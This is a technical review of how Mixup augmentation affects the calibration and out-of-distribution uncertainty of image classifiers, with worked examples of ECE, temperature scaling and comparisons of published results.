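# Effects of Mixup-style augmentation on calibration and out-of-distribution uncertainty

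## How Mixup works and how confidence is judged

Mixup trains image classifiers on blended pictures. The training program averages two photographs, say of a dog and a cat, and averages their labels in the same proportion. Zhang, Cisse and colleagues (*mixup*, 2017) introduced the method mainly to raise accuracy. On CIFAR-100, a set of 60,000 small colour photographs in 100 classes, it cut the error of an 18-layer neural network from 25.6% to 21.1%.

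A classifier also attaches a probability to each answer, and anyone who acts on the answer needs that probability to reflect how likely the answer is to be right. For example, a hospital might pass a scan to a doctor whenever the network's probability is low, which works only if low-probability answers are often wrong. Thulasidasan, Chennupati and colleagues (2019), in *On Mixup Training*, reported that Mixup makes networks less overconfident. Researchers have since disagreed about how much of that benefit remains under closer testing, and about whether it extends to images of things outside the training classes.

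### Mixing images and labels

Take two training images, x_A and x_B, with labels y_A and y_B. Each label is "one-hot", a list with a 1 for the true class and a 0 for every other class. Mixup builds a new training example from them:

$$\tilde{x} = \lambda x_A + (1-\lambda)\,x_B, \qquad \tilde{y} = \lambda y_A + (1-\lambda)\,y_B$$

The same λ, a number between 0 and 1, appears in both formulas. At λ = 0.7, every pixel is 70% dog picture and 30% cat picture, and the label puts 0.7 on "dog" and 0.3 on "cat". A label split between classes is called a soft label. The training loss on that example is lowest when the network outputs exactly 0.7 and 0.3, so training pushes the outputs to change linearly from one class to the other as the picture does. Zhang and colleagues also tried mixing only pairs from the same class, which keeps the labels hard (all the weight on one class), and this did not produce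 the accuracy gains.

At each training step, the program draws λ from a Beta(α, α) distribution, which is symmetric on the interval from 0 to 1. The parameter α sets the mixing strength. As α approaches 0, λ is usually close to 0 or 1, so almost every blend is effectively one of the original images and Mixup becomes standard training (which papers call ERM, baseline or vanilla). At α = 1, all values of λ are equally likely, and the larger of the two label shares averages 0.75. At large α, λ is usually close to 0.5, so nearly every training image is a roughly even blend of two others.

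A suitable α depends on the data. For ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes, Zhang and colleagues found that values between 0.1 and 0.4 helped and that large values made the network underfit. They used α = 1 on the CIFAR sets. When they scrambled half or more of the training labels, their best results for Mixup alone came at α = 32. Because Mixup training can differ this much, a result is hard to interpret without knowing its α.

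Two methods related to Mixup come up often. *CutMix* (Yun, Han and colleagues, 2019) pastes a rectangular patch of one image into another and mixes the labels in proportion to area, which softens them as Mixup does. *AugMix* (Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues, 2019) blends several altered copies of a single image and keeps that image's hard label, but adds a term to the loss that encourages similar predictions for the original and its altered versions. If two of these methods affect confidence differently, the labels are a plausible cause.

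### Confidence against accuracy

The last layer of a classifier produces one raw number per class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits z₁, …, z_K into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j} e^{z_j}}$$

Logits of 4, 2 and 1 become probabilities of 84%, 11% and 4%. The network predicts the class with the highest probability, and that probability (here 84%) is its confidence.

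Confidence is calibrated when it matches how often the network is right. For example, out of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8, 80 should be correct (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017, *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*). The simplest check is the confidence gap, which is mean confidence minus accuracy. A positive gap means overconfidence and a negative gap means underconfidence. Some papers reverse the subtraction, including *Combining Ensembles and Data Augmentation Can Harm Your Calibration* (Wen, Jerfel and colleagues, 2020), which plots accuracy minus confidence, so underconfidence is positive in its figures.

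A reliability diagram gives more detail. It groups predictions into bins by confidence, commonly 15 of equal width, and plots the accuracy in each bin against confidence. A calibrated network's curve follows the diagonal, and an overconfident network's curve falls below it. The diagram does not show how many predictions are in each bin, so a large departure from the diagonal may reflect only a handful of images.

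Expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number. For each bin B_m one takes the absolute difference between accuracy and mean confidence, then averages over bins, weighting each bin by its share of the n predictions:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Suppose a network's 1,000 predictions fall into two bins. The first has 600 predictions with confidence 0.95 and accuracy 0.90, and the second has 400 with confidence 0.70 and accuracy 0.60. The ECE is 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 10 = 7 percentage points. If the confidences were instead 0.85 and 0.50, with the same accuracies, the network would be underconfident in both bins, but the ECE would still be 7 points.

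| Confidence in the two bins | Accuracy in the two bins | Confidence gap | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 and 0.70 | 0.90 and 0.60 | +7 points | 7 points |
| 0.85 and 0.50 | 0.90 and 0.60 | −7 points | 7 points |
| 0.95 and 0.50 | 0.90 and 0.60 | −1 point | 7 points |

ECE measures the size of calibration error but not its direction. This matters for Mixup because it can overcorrect overconfidence, and ECE alone can't show whether a network is still somewhat overconfident or has become underconfident. The confidence gap does give a direction, but it can be close to zero even when calibration is poor. In the bottom row of the table, overconfidence in one bin nearly cancels underconfidence in the other. Judging calibration therefore requires either both numbers or the reliability diagram.

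### How far to trust an ECE figure

Binning introduces its own errors, which can make the ECE too high or too low. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) points out that opposite errors within a single bin cancel. For example, a bin might contain 100 predictions at confidence 0.81, of which 91 are right, and another 100 at 0.85, of which 75 are right. Each group is off by 10 points, but the bin's mean confidence and accuracy are both 0.83, so it adds nothing to the ECE.

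Chance has the opposite effect and inflates the estimate. Even in a perfectly calibrated network, a bin's accuracy will differ a little from its confidence because the test set is finite, and taking absolute values turns every such difference into positive error. Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, measured this bias by simulating a perfectly calibrated model whose confidences followed those of a real network on CIFAR-10 (the ten-class counterpart of CIFAR-100). With samples of 200 predictions and 15 bins, the binned estimate was systematically and substantially above the true value of zero. They found the bias most severe for perfectly calibrated models. Their experiments used a squared version of the error and a small sample, so the size of the effect does not carry over directly to the usual test sets of 10,000 images or more. Still,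 I think the field agrees that this bias makes differences of a few tenths of a point between nearly calibrated networks suspect.

The calibration score also depends on the number and placement of the bins. Using few bins gives a coarse estimate, while using many leaves some nearly empty, a trade-off that *Understanding Model Calibration* (2025) illustrates. The problem is worse for modern networks because most of their confidences fall in the top few bins, which then largely determine the score. AdaECE, the adaptive variant, chooses the bin edges so that every bin holds the same number of predictions. Roelofs and colleagues found that such bins gave a less biased estimate than bins of equal width.

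Calibration errors computed with different variants of the metric are not directly comparable. For example, the appendix to *On the Pitfall of Mixup Training for Uncertainty Calibration* evaluates an 18-layer network after standard training on CIFAR-10 and a correction of its confidence. The network's AdaECE is 0.73 points, but its ACE, which weights every equal-width bin equally however few predictions it holds, is 4.81 points.

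Chatterjee and Barber (2026), in *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration*, restate a proof that no estimator of the squared calibration error of a yes-or-no forecast can guarantee accuracy for every data distribution, however large the sample. They propose a measure that sorts predictions by forecast probability and multiplies the errors of neighbouring predictions. It needs no bins, and it comes close to the true error provided that miscalibration does not change abruptly between nearby probabilities.

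### Temperature scaling, label smoothing and deep ensembles

Temperature scaling corrects confidence after training. It divides all logits by a single number T, the temperature, chosen to give the best probabilities on held-out images. With the logits 4, 2 and 1 from above, T = 2 lowers the confidence from 84% to 63%, and T = 0.5 raises it to 98%. The order of the classes never changes, so accuracy stays the same. *On Temperature Scaling and Conformal Prediction of Deep Classifiers* (2024) describes temperature scaling as arguably the most common calibration method and notes that the fitted T is typically above 1, because networks are often overconfident. An underconfident network needs a T below 1.

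Temperature scaling fits a single number, takes little compute, and often reduces ECE substantially. Guo and colleagues used it to reduce the ECE of a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100 from 16.53 to 1.26 points. It therefore matters whether a study reports raw ECE, measured before temperature scaling, or recalibrated ECE, measured after, because temperature scaling may have achieved the same improvement in raw ECE anyway. However, temperature scaling moves every confidence in the same direction, so it cannot correct the network in the bottom row of the table, which needs lower confidence in one bin and higher confidence in the other.

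Label smoothing changes the labels but not the images. It takes a small fixed share of each label's weight and spreads it evenly over all classes. With ten classes and a share of 0.1, the true class keeps 0.91 and each other class gets 0.01. A network that fits these labels perfectly will give 91% confidence to training images it always classifies correctly. Thulasidasan and colleagues and Wen and colleagues describe a version that spreads the share over only the wrong classes, which leaves the true class 0.90. Mixup's labels, by contrast, vary from one example to the next, and the blended image contains visible evidence for both classes.

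A deep ensemble averages the predicted probabilities of several networks that have the same design but are each trained from a different random start. Wen and colleagues use four networks. Averaging lowers confidence wherever the members disagree. For example, if one network gives dog 0.9 and cat 0.1, and another gives dog 0.3 and cat 0.7, the ensemble gives dog 0.6 and cat 0.4, although the members' confidences average 0.8. The ensemble's confidence can never exceed the mean confidence of its members. This usually helps when the members are overconfident, but it can worsen calibration if they are already underconfident.

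### Calibration and detection

Papers on Mixup often use the general term "uncertainty", which covers three separate tests. For a classifier of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, calibration on clean images measures how closely the classifier's confidence matches its accuracy on ordinary test photographs from the same collection. Calibration under dataset shift measures the same thing on altered or newly collected photographs of those classes. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection checks whether some score separates photographs of those classes from pictures of anything else, such as house numbers.

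The usual shifted test sets apply 15 kinds of corruption, including noise, blur and weather effects, at five levels of severity. Hendrycks and colleagues cite a rise in classification error from 22% on the ordinary ImageNet test set to 64% on its corrupted version. A model that is well calibrated on clean images may be poorly calibrated on corrupted ones, even after temperature scaling, because the temperature is fitted to clean held-out images.

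Papers also use "out-of-distribution" inconsistently. Wen and colleagues use it for corrupted images of known classes, and *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) uses "OOD datasets" for variants of ImageNet. Every image in both cases still has a right answer, so one can compare confidence with accuracy. A house number shown to a classifier of animals and vehicles has no right answer among the ten classes, so a detection test measures only how well confidence ranks familiar images above unfamiliar ones.

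The standard measure of that ranking is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen known-class image scores higher than a randomly chosen unknown-class image. Suppose three known images score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and two unknown ones score 0.7 and 0.5. The known image scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 83%, compared with 50% for guessing.

AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, so a network can detect unknown classes well and still be badly calibrated, or the reverse. A network that is right 95% of the time on known classes, with confidences between 0.50 and 0.60, is badly underconfident. If its confidences on unknown classes lie between 0.30 and 0.40, its AUROC is still 100%. Another network might give 90% confidence to every image, known or unknown, and be right on 90% of the known ones. It is perfectly calibrated on known images, but its AUROC is 50%.

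Four scores are common in detection tests. Maximum softmax probability is the confidence itself, and Guo and colleagues credit Hendrycks and Gimpel (2017) with using it to identify unfamiliar inputs. The maximum logit score is the largest logit, or raw output before softmax. The energy score is the logarithm of the sum of the logits' exponentials, with the sign set so that known images should score high. Nearest-neighbour distance measures how far an image is from the closest training images in the network's internal representation, and a short distance suggests a known class.

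The choice of score matters because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. Logits of 10, 6 and 4 give the same probabilities as logits of 4, 0 and −2, with a confidence of 98%, but the maximum logit and the energy score each differ by 6. A training method that changes the overall size of the logits can therefore affect detection by these scores without changing the confidences. Temperature scaling does not undo such a change, because dividing every image's logits by the same T preserves the ranking of images by maximum logit, and so the AUROC of that score.

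## Single networks tested on clean images

The most direct way to measure Mixup's effect on confidence is to train the same network with and without it and compare the two versions on ordinary test photographs. Thulasidasan and colleagues (2019) did this and found the Mixup networks better calibrated. Maroñas, Ramos and Paredes (2020), in *On Calibration of Mixup Training for Deep Neural Networks*, made the same comparison with other networks and found that Mixup worsened calibration on four of five datasets. These results conflict less than they seem to, because Mixup lowers confidence, and whether that helps depends on the size of α and on how overconfident the network would otherwise be. Every ECE in this section is raw.

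### The 2019 experiments

Thulasidasan and colleagues trained VGG-16, a plain 16-layer convolutional network, on STL-10 (photographs in ten classes) and both CIFAR sets. They also trained ResNets, convolutional networks with shortcut connections that let signals skip layers, using ResNet-34 on the CIFAR sets and ResNet-18 on Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing). They trained on these sets for 200 epochs, or passes through the training images. Unless they noted otherwise, they took the calibration figures from the epoch with the best validation result.

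Besides standard training, they compared Mixup with label smoothing and with an entropy penalty, a loss term that grows when the network puts nearly all its probability on one class. All three methods discourage the network from pushing its probabilities towards 100%, which keeps lowering the loss under one-hot labels even after the network classifies every training image correctly. A VGG-16 given standard training on CIFAR-100 began underconfident, but its confidence kept rising after its accuracy levelled off, and it finished overconfident. With Mixup, confidence stayed much closer to accuracy at the same epochs. Across the small image sets, Mixup generally did best of the methods they tried.

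They also defined an overconfidence error (OE), on the grounds that confident mistakes do the most harm:

$$\text{OE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\Bigl[\text{conf}(B_m)\times\max\bigl(\text{conf}(B_m)-\text{acc}(B_m),\,0\bigr)\Bigr]$$

For the overconfident two-bin network in the earlier example, which had an ECE of 7 points, the OE is 0.6 × 0.95 × 5 + 0.4 × 0.70 × 10, or about 5.7 points. A bin whose confidence is below its accuracy adds nothing to the OE. A badly underconfident network can therefore have an OE of zero, so a low OE indicates good calibration only if the ECE is low too.

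### What happens as α grows

The two measures came apart when they varied α. OE fell steadily as α rose. ECE fell at first, was lowest for α between 0.2 and 0.4, and then climbed again because the networks had become underconfident. The appendix gives figures for ResNet-18:

| Training | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 ECE | CIFAR-100 accuracy | CIFAR-100 ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95.12% | 2.3 points | 78.28% | 4.9 points |
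| Mixup, α = 0.4 (CIFAR-10) or 0.5 (CIFAR-100) | 96.16% | 1.9 points | 79.57% | 3.5 points |
| Mixup, α = 1 | 96.04% | 10 points | 79.54% | 9.1 points |
| Label smoothing, share 0.1 | 95.51% | 8.9 points | 79.08% | 6.6 points |

The entropy penalty gave 4.6 points on CIFAR-10. (Its CIFAR-100 entry works out at 60 points as printed, which looks like a misprint.)

The paper that started the subject already contained the underconfidence result. Using α = 1, as Zhang and colleagues had on the CIFAR sets, would have improved accuracy but made the ECE about four times as high on CIFAR-10 and nearly twice as high on CIFAR-100.

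The table implies that most of the calibration error at α = 1 on CIFAR-10 is underconfidence. Confidence cannot exceed 100%, so when a network is wrong on 4% of images, overconfidence can account for at most 4 points of its ECE. The other 6 or more of the 10 points must be underconfidence. The same subtraction gives a minimum for underconfidence in any paper that reports accuracy and ECE but not the sign of the gap, provided the ECE is larger than the error rate.

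The mixed labels partly explain the underconfidence. When the two images come from different classes, the larger label share averages about 0.90 at α = 0.2, 0.84 at α = 0.4, 0.75 at α = 1 and 0.69 at α = 2. Some of the lower confidence learned from these labels evidently carries over to unmixed test photographs. Thulasidasan and colleagues also point to "manifold intrusion", in which a blend resembles a genuine image but carries a different, split label. Large α makes this more likely because more blends lie far from any real photograph.

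The benefit at a well-chosen α is much smaller than the damage at α = 1. The benefit on CIFAR-10 is 0.4 points, which is close to the difference that binning error alone could produce. On CIFAR-100 it is 1.4 points, but another table in the same appendix lists what appears to be the same network, with the same accuracy of 79.57%, at an ECE of 4.7. That figure would reduce the benefit to 0.2 points. For ResNet-18, the evidence that Mixup can harm calibration is therefore stronger than the evidence that it helps.

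### ImageNet, long runs and text

For ImageNet, Thulasidasan and colleagues trained ResNet-50 and the deeper ResNeXt-101 until the correct class was among the five most probable for 93% of images. Mixup improved calibration here too, although a network has less chance to memorise such a large dataset. It calibrated ResNeXt-101 better than label smoothing did, but not ResNet-50. Mixup was also about 0.4 points more accurate than the other methods.

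To test whether Mixup only postpones overconfidence, they also extended training on the CIFAR sets to 1,000 epochs. Under standard training, the network fitted its training images perfectly, with the loss near zero. Under Mixup, the loss stayed well above zero because the network was almost never trained on the same blend twice. ECE showed no upward trend, so Mixup's effect on calibration does not come from stopping early.

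Training length strongly affected calibration with Manifold Mixup, a variant that blends the network's internal activations as well as its inputs. On CIFAR-100, an 18-layer network trained with Manifold Mixup had an ECE of 22 points after 200 epochs and 6 after 2,000. Ordinary Mixup reached 4.7 points after 200 epochs. On CIFAR-10, the longer training raised the 18-layer network's ECE from 4.7 to 7.7 points but lowered a 34-layer network's from 4.0 to 0.7. Each run used its own learning-rate schedule, so the number of epochs may not fully explain the differences.

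Averaging two sentences word by word gives nonsense, so for text they mixed the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words inside the network. Mixing improved calibration and reduced overconfidence on all three datasets they tried, two of film reviews and one of questions sorted by type. They used a small convolutional network because they wanted to study calibration rather than compete with the best language models of 2019.

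### The 2020 counter-evidence

Maroñas and colleagues tested ResNets, wide ResNets (fewer layers, each with more channels) and DenseNets, in which each layer receives the outputs of many earlier ones. They trained each type in several sizes, with and without dropout, which switches off random units during training. Their datasets were the two CIFAR sets, SVHN (photographs of house-number digits), Caltech Birds with 200 species and Stanford Cars with 196 models. For Birds and Cars they started from networks already trained on ImageNet and fine-tuned them. The table gives averages over all networks:

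| Dataset | ECE, standard | ECE, Mixup | Accuracy, Mixup | ECE, Mixup with their added loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3.41 | 4.35 | 96.01% | 1.62 |
| CIFAR-100 | 11.57 | 3.71 | 80.04% | 2.42 |
| SVHN | 1.90 | 5.00 | 96.41% | 2.17 |
| Birds | 2.39 | 14.22 | 79.63% | 4.95 |
| Cars | 2.06 | 18.13 | 86.67% | 2.84 |

The pattern is the same for the best network on each dataset. On Cars, for example, Mixup raised the ECE from 2.57 to 18.10 points. Lower accuracy does not explain the worse calibration, because Mixup improved average accuracy on four of the five datasets and barely changed it on Cars.

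The main results do not report whether the networks are overconfident or underconfident, but the subtraction described above shows this in most cases. The Cars networks are wrong on 13.3% of images, so at least 4.8 of the 18.1 points of ECE come from underconfidence. The Mixup ECE also exceeds the error rate on CIFAR-10 and SVHN. It does not on Birds, so the direction there is uncertain, though it would be odd if the increase from 2.4 to 14.2 points came from overconfidence, since the method lowers confidence everywhere else.

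Their theoretical objection is that Mixup ignores how the classes are actually distributed. If nine out of ten real pictures midway between typical dogs and typical cats are dogs, a calibrated network should give such a picture 90% for "dog". Mixup trains the network to give it 50%, because it sets the label by the picture's position on the line between the two classes. The two numbers agree only if the true class proportions change linearly along that line. Maroñas and colleagues suggest that the CIFAR-100 classes may happen to come close to this.

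The argument shows that Mixup doesn't guarantee good calibration, but not which datasets it will make worse. The table suggests a simpler explanation for the CIFAR-100 result. CIFAR-100 is the only dataset where standard training left a large error, 11.57 points, for Mixup to remove.

Their remedy, Auto-Regularized-Confidence (ARC), adds a penalty to the ordinary loss. In its simplest form, which they found a reliable choice, it is

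$$\text{ARC} = \bigl(\text{mean confidence in the batch} - \text{accuracy in the batch}\bigr)^2$$

The penalty treats the accuracy on each batch (the group of images the network processes in one training step) as constant when gradients are computed, so it acts only through the confidences. The ordinary loss still uses the blended image, but for most datasets the penalty worked better on the two original images separately. Adding the penalty cut Mixup's ECE on all five datasets, though on SVHN, Birds and Cars the result was still slightly worse than standard training. Without Mixup, the penalty barely changed ECE (3.37 points against 3.41 on CIFAR-10). A standard network classifies nearly all its training images correctly, so matching its confidence to its training accuracy pushes confidence towards 100%.

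### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement on CIFAR-10 may come from differences in α. Maroñas and colleagues used the original Mixup paper's α for the datasets it covered and tuned α on held-out images for the others. They do not report the values, but this would mean α = 1 for the CIFAR datasets. Thulasidasan and colleagues also found a worse ECE on CIFAR-10 at α = 1, so the two studies may agree at that value.

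The CIFAR-100 results need another explanation, since Mixup with α = 1 raised ECE from 4.9 to 9.1 points in 2019, while Mixup lowered it from 11.57 to 3.71 in 2020. The baseline ECE was more than twice as high in 2020. If Mixup lowers confidence by a similar amount in both cases, it makes the slightly overconfident 2019 network underconfident and brings the 2020 network's confidence close to its accuracy. Part of the 2020 improvement also came from a 2.8-point rise in accuracy, which narrowed the gap between accuracy and confidence.

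A more recent sweep fits this account. Ni, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Two Classifiers via A Simplex ETF Structure for Model Calibration*, trained a 28-layer wide ResNet at six values of α and measured these ECEs, in points:

| α | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mixing | 6.38 | 21.63 | 3.32 |
| 0.1 | 2.39 | 8.48 | 1.65 |
| 0.3 | 3.38 | 2.64 | 6.92 |
| 0.5 | 6.00 | 3.97 | 9.36 |
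| 0.8 | 10.22 | 6.12 | 11.46 |
| 1.0 | 9.93 | 6.43 | 13.22 |
| 2.0 | 12.50 | 8.64 | 13.13 |

On CIFAR-100, where the standard network is calibrated worst, Mixup improves calibration at every α. On CIFAR-10 it stops helping somewhere between α = 0.5 and 0.8. On SVHN it helps only at α = 0.1, and is already slightly worse than the standard network at α = 0.2, the setting of the paper's main comparison (3.75 points). A researcher using α = 1 would report that Mixup helps on CIFAR-100 and harms calibration on the other two datasets, exactly as in 2020.

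The sweep probably overstates Mixup's benefit, though. The standard network reached only 91.34% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Elsewhere in the same paper, a similar 26-layer network with a different training recipe reached 96.03% with an ECE of 3.37, leaving far less overconfidence for Mixup to remove. On Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced ImageNet with 200 classes, Ni and colleagues found that Mixup lowered the ECE of a ResNet-50 from 4.38 to 3.85 but again worsened the calibration of the network that was better calibrated without it, raising the ECE of a ResNet-101 from 2.50 to 3.98.

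Maroñas and colleagues blame architecture, because they used much deeper networks, such as ResNet-101 and DenseNet-121, and Guo and colleagues had found that depth worsens calibration. This explanation seems weak. Deeper networks are usually worse calibrated because they are more overconfident, so Mixup should have more to correct. They also report that ResNet-18, which is among the shallowest, was the only network that Mixup did not improve on CIFAR-100.

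Later measurements with a common training schedule also count against depth as the main cause. In *Deep Neural Network Calibration by Reducing Classifier Shift with Stochastic Masking*, Ni, Zhao and colleagues (2025), the same group that ran the α sweep, trained four networks for 350 epochs each. Mixup improved all four on CIFAR-100, with DenseNet-121 going from 16.04 to 4.80 points. On CIFAR-10 it improved three, including DenseNet-121 (3.68 to 2.25), while ResNet-110 went from 4.06 to 4.27. They used a single random seed, so the ResNet-110 difference could easily be chance. Their Tiny-ImageNet results are inconclusive because Mixup has 3.26 points in one table and 7.52 in another, compared with 5.53 for the standard network.

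The choice of epoch should also matter. Confidence keeps rising after accuracy has levelled off, so picking the most accurate epoch can select a standard network before it is fully overconfident, which makes Mixup's advantage look smaller. That may be one reason why the standard ResNet-18 of 2019 had an ECE of only 4.9 points on CIFAR-100. But none of these studies reports varying the epoch rule or the architecture alone at a stated α, so how many points each contributes is unknown. The effect of α is much better established. In the 2025 sweep, changing α moved the ECE of one network design by 10 points on CIFAR-10 and by more than 11 on SVHN.

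### Newer networks

Large calibration errors still appear in recent work. *Improving Mixup Calibration with Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) reports 95.60% accuracy and an ECE of 14.03 points for an 18-layer network trained with Mixup on CIFAR-10. At that accuracy, overconfidence can contribute at most 4.4 points, so at least 9.6 must come from underconfidence.

There is less evidence on vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. In *MergeMix* (2025), the best mixing method designed for transformers had an ECE of 6.7 points with DeiT-Tiny and 9.7 with ViT-Small on CIFAR-100, after 200 epochs of training. These figures are for variants of Mixup rather than plain Mixup.

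The 2020 results on Birds and Cars deserve more attention because many practitioners now fine-tune a pretrained network. Mixup raised the ECE of those networks from about 2 points to 14 and 18. Pretrained transformers can also have a low ECE before Mixup is applied. In their paper on balancing two classifiers, Ni and colleagues report 1.75 points for a standard ViT-B/16, a mid-sized transformer, with 92.67% accuracy on CIFAR-100. They list no Mixup result for it, but a large α would probably make it underconfident, since it has so little overconfidence to remove.

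Results are more favourable for distillation, in which a small "student" network learns to match the output probabilities of a larger "teacher". In *Beyond Dark Knowledge*, Medina, Honeine and colleagues (2026) applied Mixup only while training the student and report that overconfidence fell by an order of magnitude on CIFAR and ImageNet. However, the teacher's probabilities are also soft labels, so the improvement cannot be attributed to Mixup alone.

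The sign of the gap matters in practice, for example in a network with several exits. Such a network has classifiers at successive depths and stops at the first one whose confidence passes a threshold, which saves computation on easy images. If an early exit makes a confident mistake, the network stops before the image reaches a better classifier. *ADC-RANet* (Severino de Araujo, Hollard and colleagues, 2026) trained a network with eight exits on CIFAR-100, using α = 2 and three random seeds. Mixup reduced the confidence gap at every exit, from +7 to +1 points at the first, from +48 to +21 at the fifth and from +40 to +11 at the eighth. Temperature scaling reduced the gap less, leaving +40 at the fifth exit and +28 at the eighth.

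Overconfidence is surprising with α = 2, and the choice of images probably explains it. The gap at each exit seems to cover only the images that stop there. The last classifier of the standard network is right on 74% of the full test set, so a gap of 40 points on that set would require a mean confidence of 114%. Only hard images reach the late exits, and they stop before the last exit only if the network is confident about them, so this selection favours overconfident predictions. The same network could be underconfident on the test set as a whole.

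With the threshold at 80% confidence, Mixup raised accuracy on the images that stopped at the first exit from 87.7% to 95.1%. It also reduced the share of images stopping there from 58% to 41%, so the network used more computation overall.

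## Comparisons made after temperature scaling

Raw ECE is measured before temperature scaling, which many users would apply anyway. Temperature scaling needs only a few thousand labelled images that the network has not trained on, while switching to Mixup means retraining the network. A user who has those images therefore needs to know which network is better calibrated after temperature scaling.

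Comparing raw ECE can be misleading, because training on soft labels already has some of the effect of temperature scaling. The last layer of a network computes the logit for class c as w_c·f + b_c, where f is the list of features that the earlier layers extract from the image. *Impact of Regularization on Calibration and Robustness* (2024) reports that soft-label training shrinks these features. If f shrinks by a factor T, the logit becomes (w_c·f)/T + b_c, which is almost the same as dividing it by a temperature of T. Confidence falls and the predicted class mostly stays the same. A raw ECE comparison therefore measures a partly corrected network against an uncorrected one.

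### The 2023 comparison

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *On the Pitfall of Mixup for Uncertainty Calibration*, compared Mixup with standard training before and after temperature scaling. They trained ResNets with 18, 50, 110 and 152 layers on SVHN, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, using α = 0.1, 0.5 and 1, and averaged three runs of each.

Besides raw ECE, the paper reports recalibrated ECE, with the temperature chosen on 5,000 or 10,000 held-out images, and "optimal ECE", with the temperature chosen on the test images. Choosing the second temperature requires the test labels, so it can't be used in practice. Optimal ECE is the lowest ECE that any single temperature can reach on those images, which makes it a lower bound on recalibrated ECE. The paper calls a network more "calibratable" if it has lower ECE after temperature scaling.

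The table averages their results over the four networks. Each cell gives ECE in points before and after temperature scaling.

| Dataset | Standard | Mixup, α = 0.1 | Mixup, α = 0.5 | Mixup, α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 2.5 → 0.76 | 2.4 → 1.04 | 9.5 → 1.23 | 13.8 → 1.12 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3.6 → 0.73 | 2.5 → 1.08 | 6.5 → 1.08 | 11.3 → 0.86 |
| CIFAR-100 | 11.8 → 2.51 | 5.2 → 1.67 | 5.6 → 2.41 | 8.9 → 2.61 |
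| Tiny-ImageNet | 21.5 → 1.31 | 9.1 → 1.56 | 3.3 → 1.53 | 6.3 → 1.85 |

Mixup had the lower raw ECE in nearly 60% of the 48 comparisons, but after temperature scaling it had the higher ECE in about 82% of cases. The reversal is clearest on Tiny-ImageNet. Mixup with α = 0.5 cut the raw ECE from 21.5 to 3.3 points, but temperature scaling alone brought the standard networks down to 1.31, slightly below the 1.53 for Mixup with temperature scaling.

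For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the raw ECE was 3.33 points with standard training and 12.1 with Mixup at α = 1. Temperature scaling reduced these to 0.65 and 0.94, narrowing the gap from almost 9 points to 0.29. The ECEs at the optimal temperatures were 0.59 and 0.85, so better temperatures would not have closed the gap.

### How large the difference is

The 82% figure is the share of comparisons in which Mixup did worse, regardless of the size of the difference. Based on the printed values, recalibrated ECE was higher with Mixup in 39 comparisons, lower in seven and equal in two. In 30 of the 39, the increase was under half a point. The three largest differences overall, all about 1.3 points, favoured Mixup.

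All three were on CIFAR-100, where the result depends on α. At α = 0.1, Mixup improved the recalibrated ECE of all four networks (for ResNet-110, from 2.64 to 1.37) and raised their accuracy by an average of 2 points. At α = 1, it improved the recalibrated ECE of only ResNet-18. The 48 comparisons are not independent, because each standard network is the baseline for three of them.

Wang and colleagues found the pattern more consistent in larger networks. Counting recalibrated and optimal ECE together, Mixup did better in 12 of 48 cases with ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 but only 4 of 48 with the 110- and 152-layer networks. However, ten of those 12 cases came from ResNet-18, and Mixup did no better with ResNet-50 than with the deeper networks, so the evidence for a steady effect of depth is weak.

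Binning error is also a concern, since all these networks are close to calibrated after temperature scaling. Suppose a perfectly calibrated network places 9,000 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images in the top bin and spreads the rest evenly over ten lower bins. Chance variation in the bins' accuracies would still give it an ECE of 0.4 to 0.5 points, so much of the standard networks' 0.73 may be noise. But the same noise affects the Mixup networks, and all four scored between 1.04 and 1.12 at α = 0.1, so a small real difference is likely.

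The choice of bins affects this comparison more than noise does. The appendix to the 2023 paper shows a wider gap on CIFAR-10 when each bin holds the same number of predictions (AdaECE). AdaECE averages 0.73 points for standard training and 2.04 for Mixup at α = 0.1. Equal-count bins reveal more of the error because they split up the crowded top bin, where opposite errors can cancel. At least on CIFAR-10, this is better evidence for the claim than ordinary ECE.

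### What one temperature can repair

A single temperature works well when a network is underconfident throughout or overconfident throughout. In the ResNet-18 example, where accuracy at α = 1 was 95.8%, at least 7.9 of the 12.1 points of raw ECE came from underconfidence, and a temperature below 1 removes most of that. Not every Mixup network needs a temperature below 1. *Beyond One-Hot Labels* (Luo, Tao and colleagues, 2025) reports a fitted temperature of 1.3 for a ResNet-50 trained with Mixup on CIFAR-100, so that network was still overconfident before scaling.

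A single temperature may not calibrate all of a network's predictions if they need different corrections. Suppose a two-class network gives 80% confidence to a group of easy images and gets 95% of them right. A temperature of 0.47 raises that confidence to the correct 95%, and it raises the confidence on a second group of images from 60% to 70%. If the network is right on 70% of the second group, this temperature calibrates both groups. If it is right on only 60%, the second group was already calibrated and is now 10 points overconfident, so no single temperature can calibrate both.

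Histogram binning can handle this case because it replaces each confidence with the network's accuracy on held-out images in the same bin. In the 2023 appendix, Mixup was worse calibrated than standard training after binning in 15 of 18 comparisons, which covered ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 on the CIFAR sets and SVHN. For ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, the Mixup network (α = 1) had an ECE of 2.66 points after temperature scaling and 1.38 after binning, while the standard network had 2.41 and 1.02. Binning could therefore correct about half of the error that temperature scaling left in each network.

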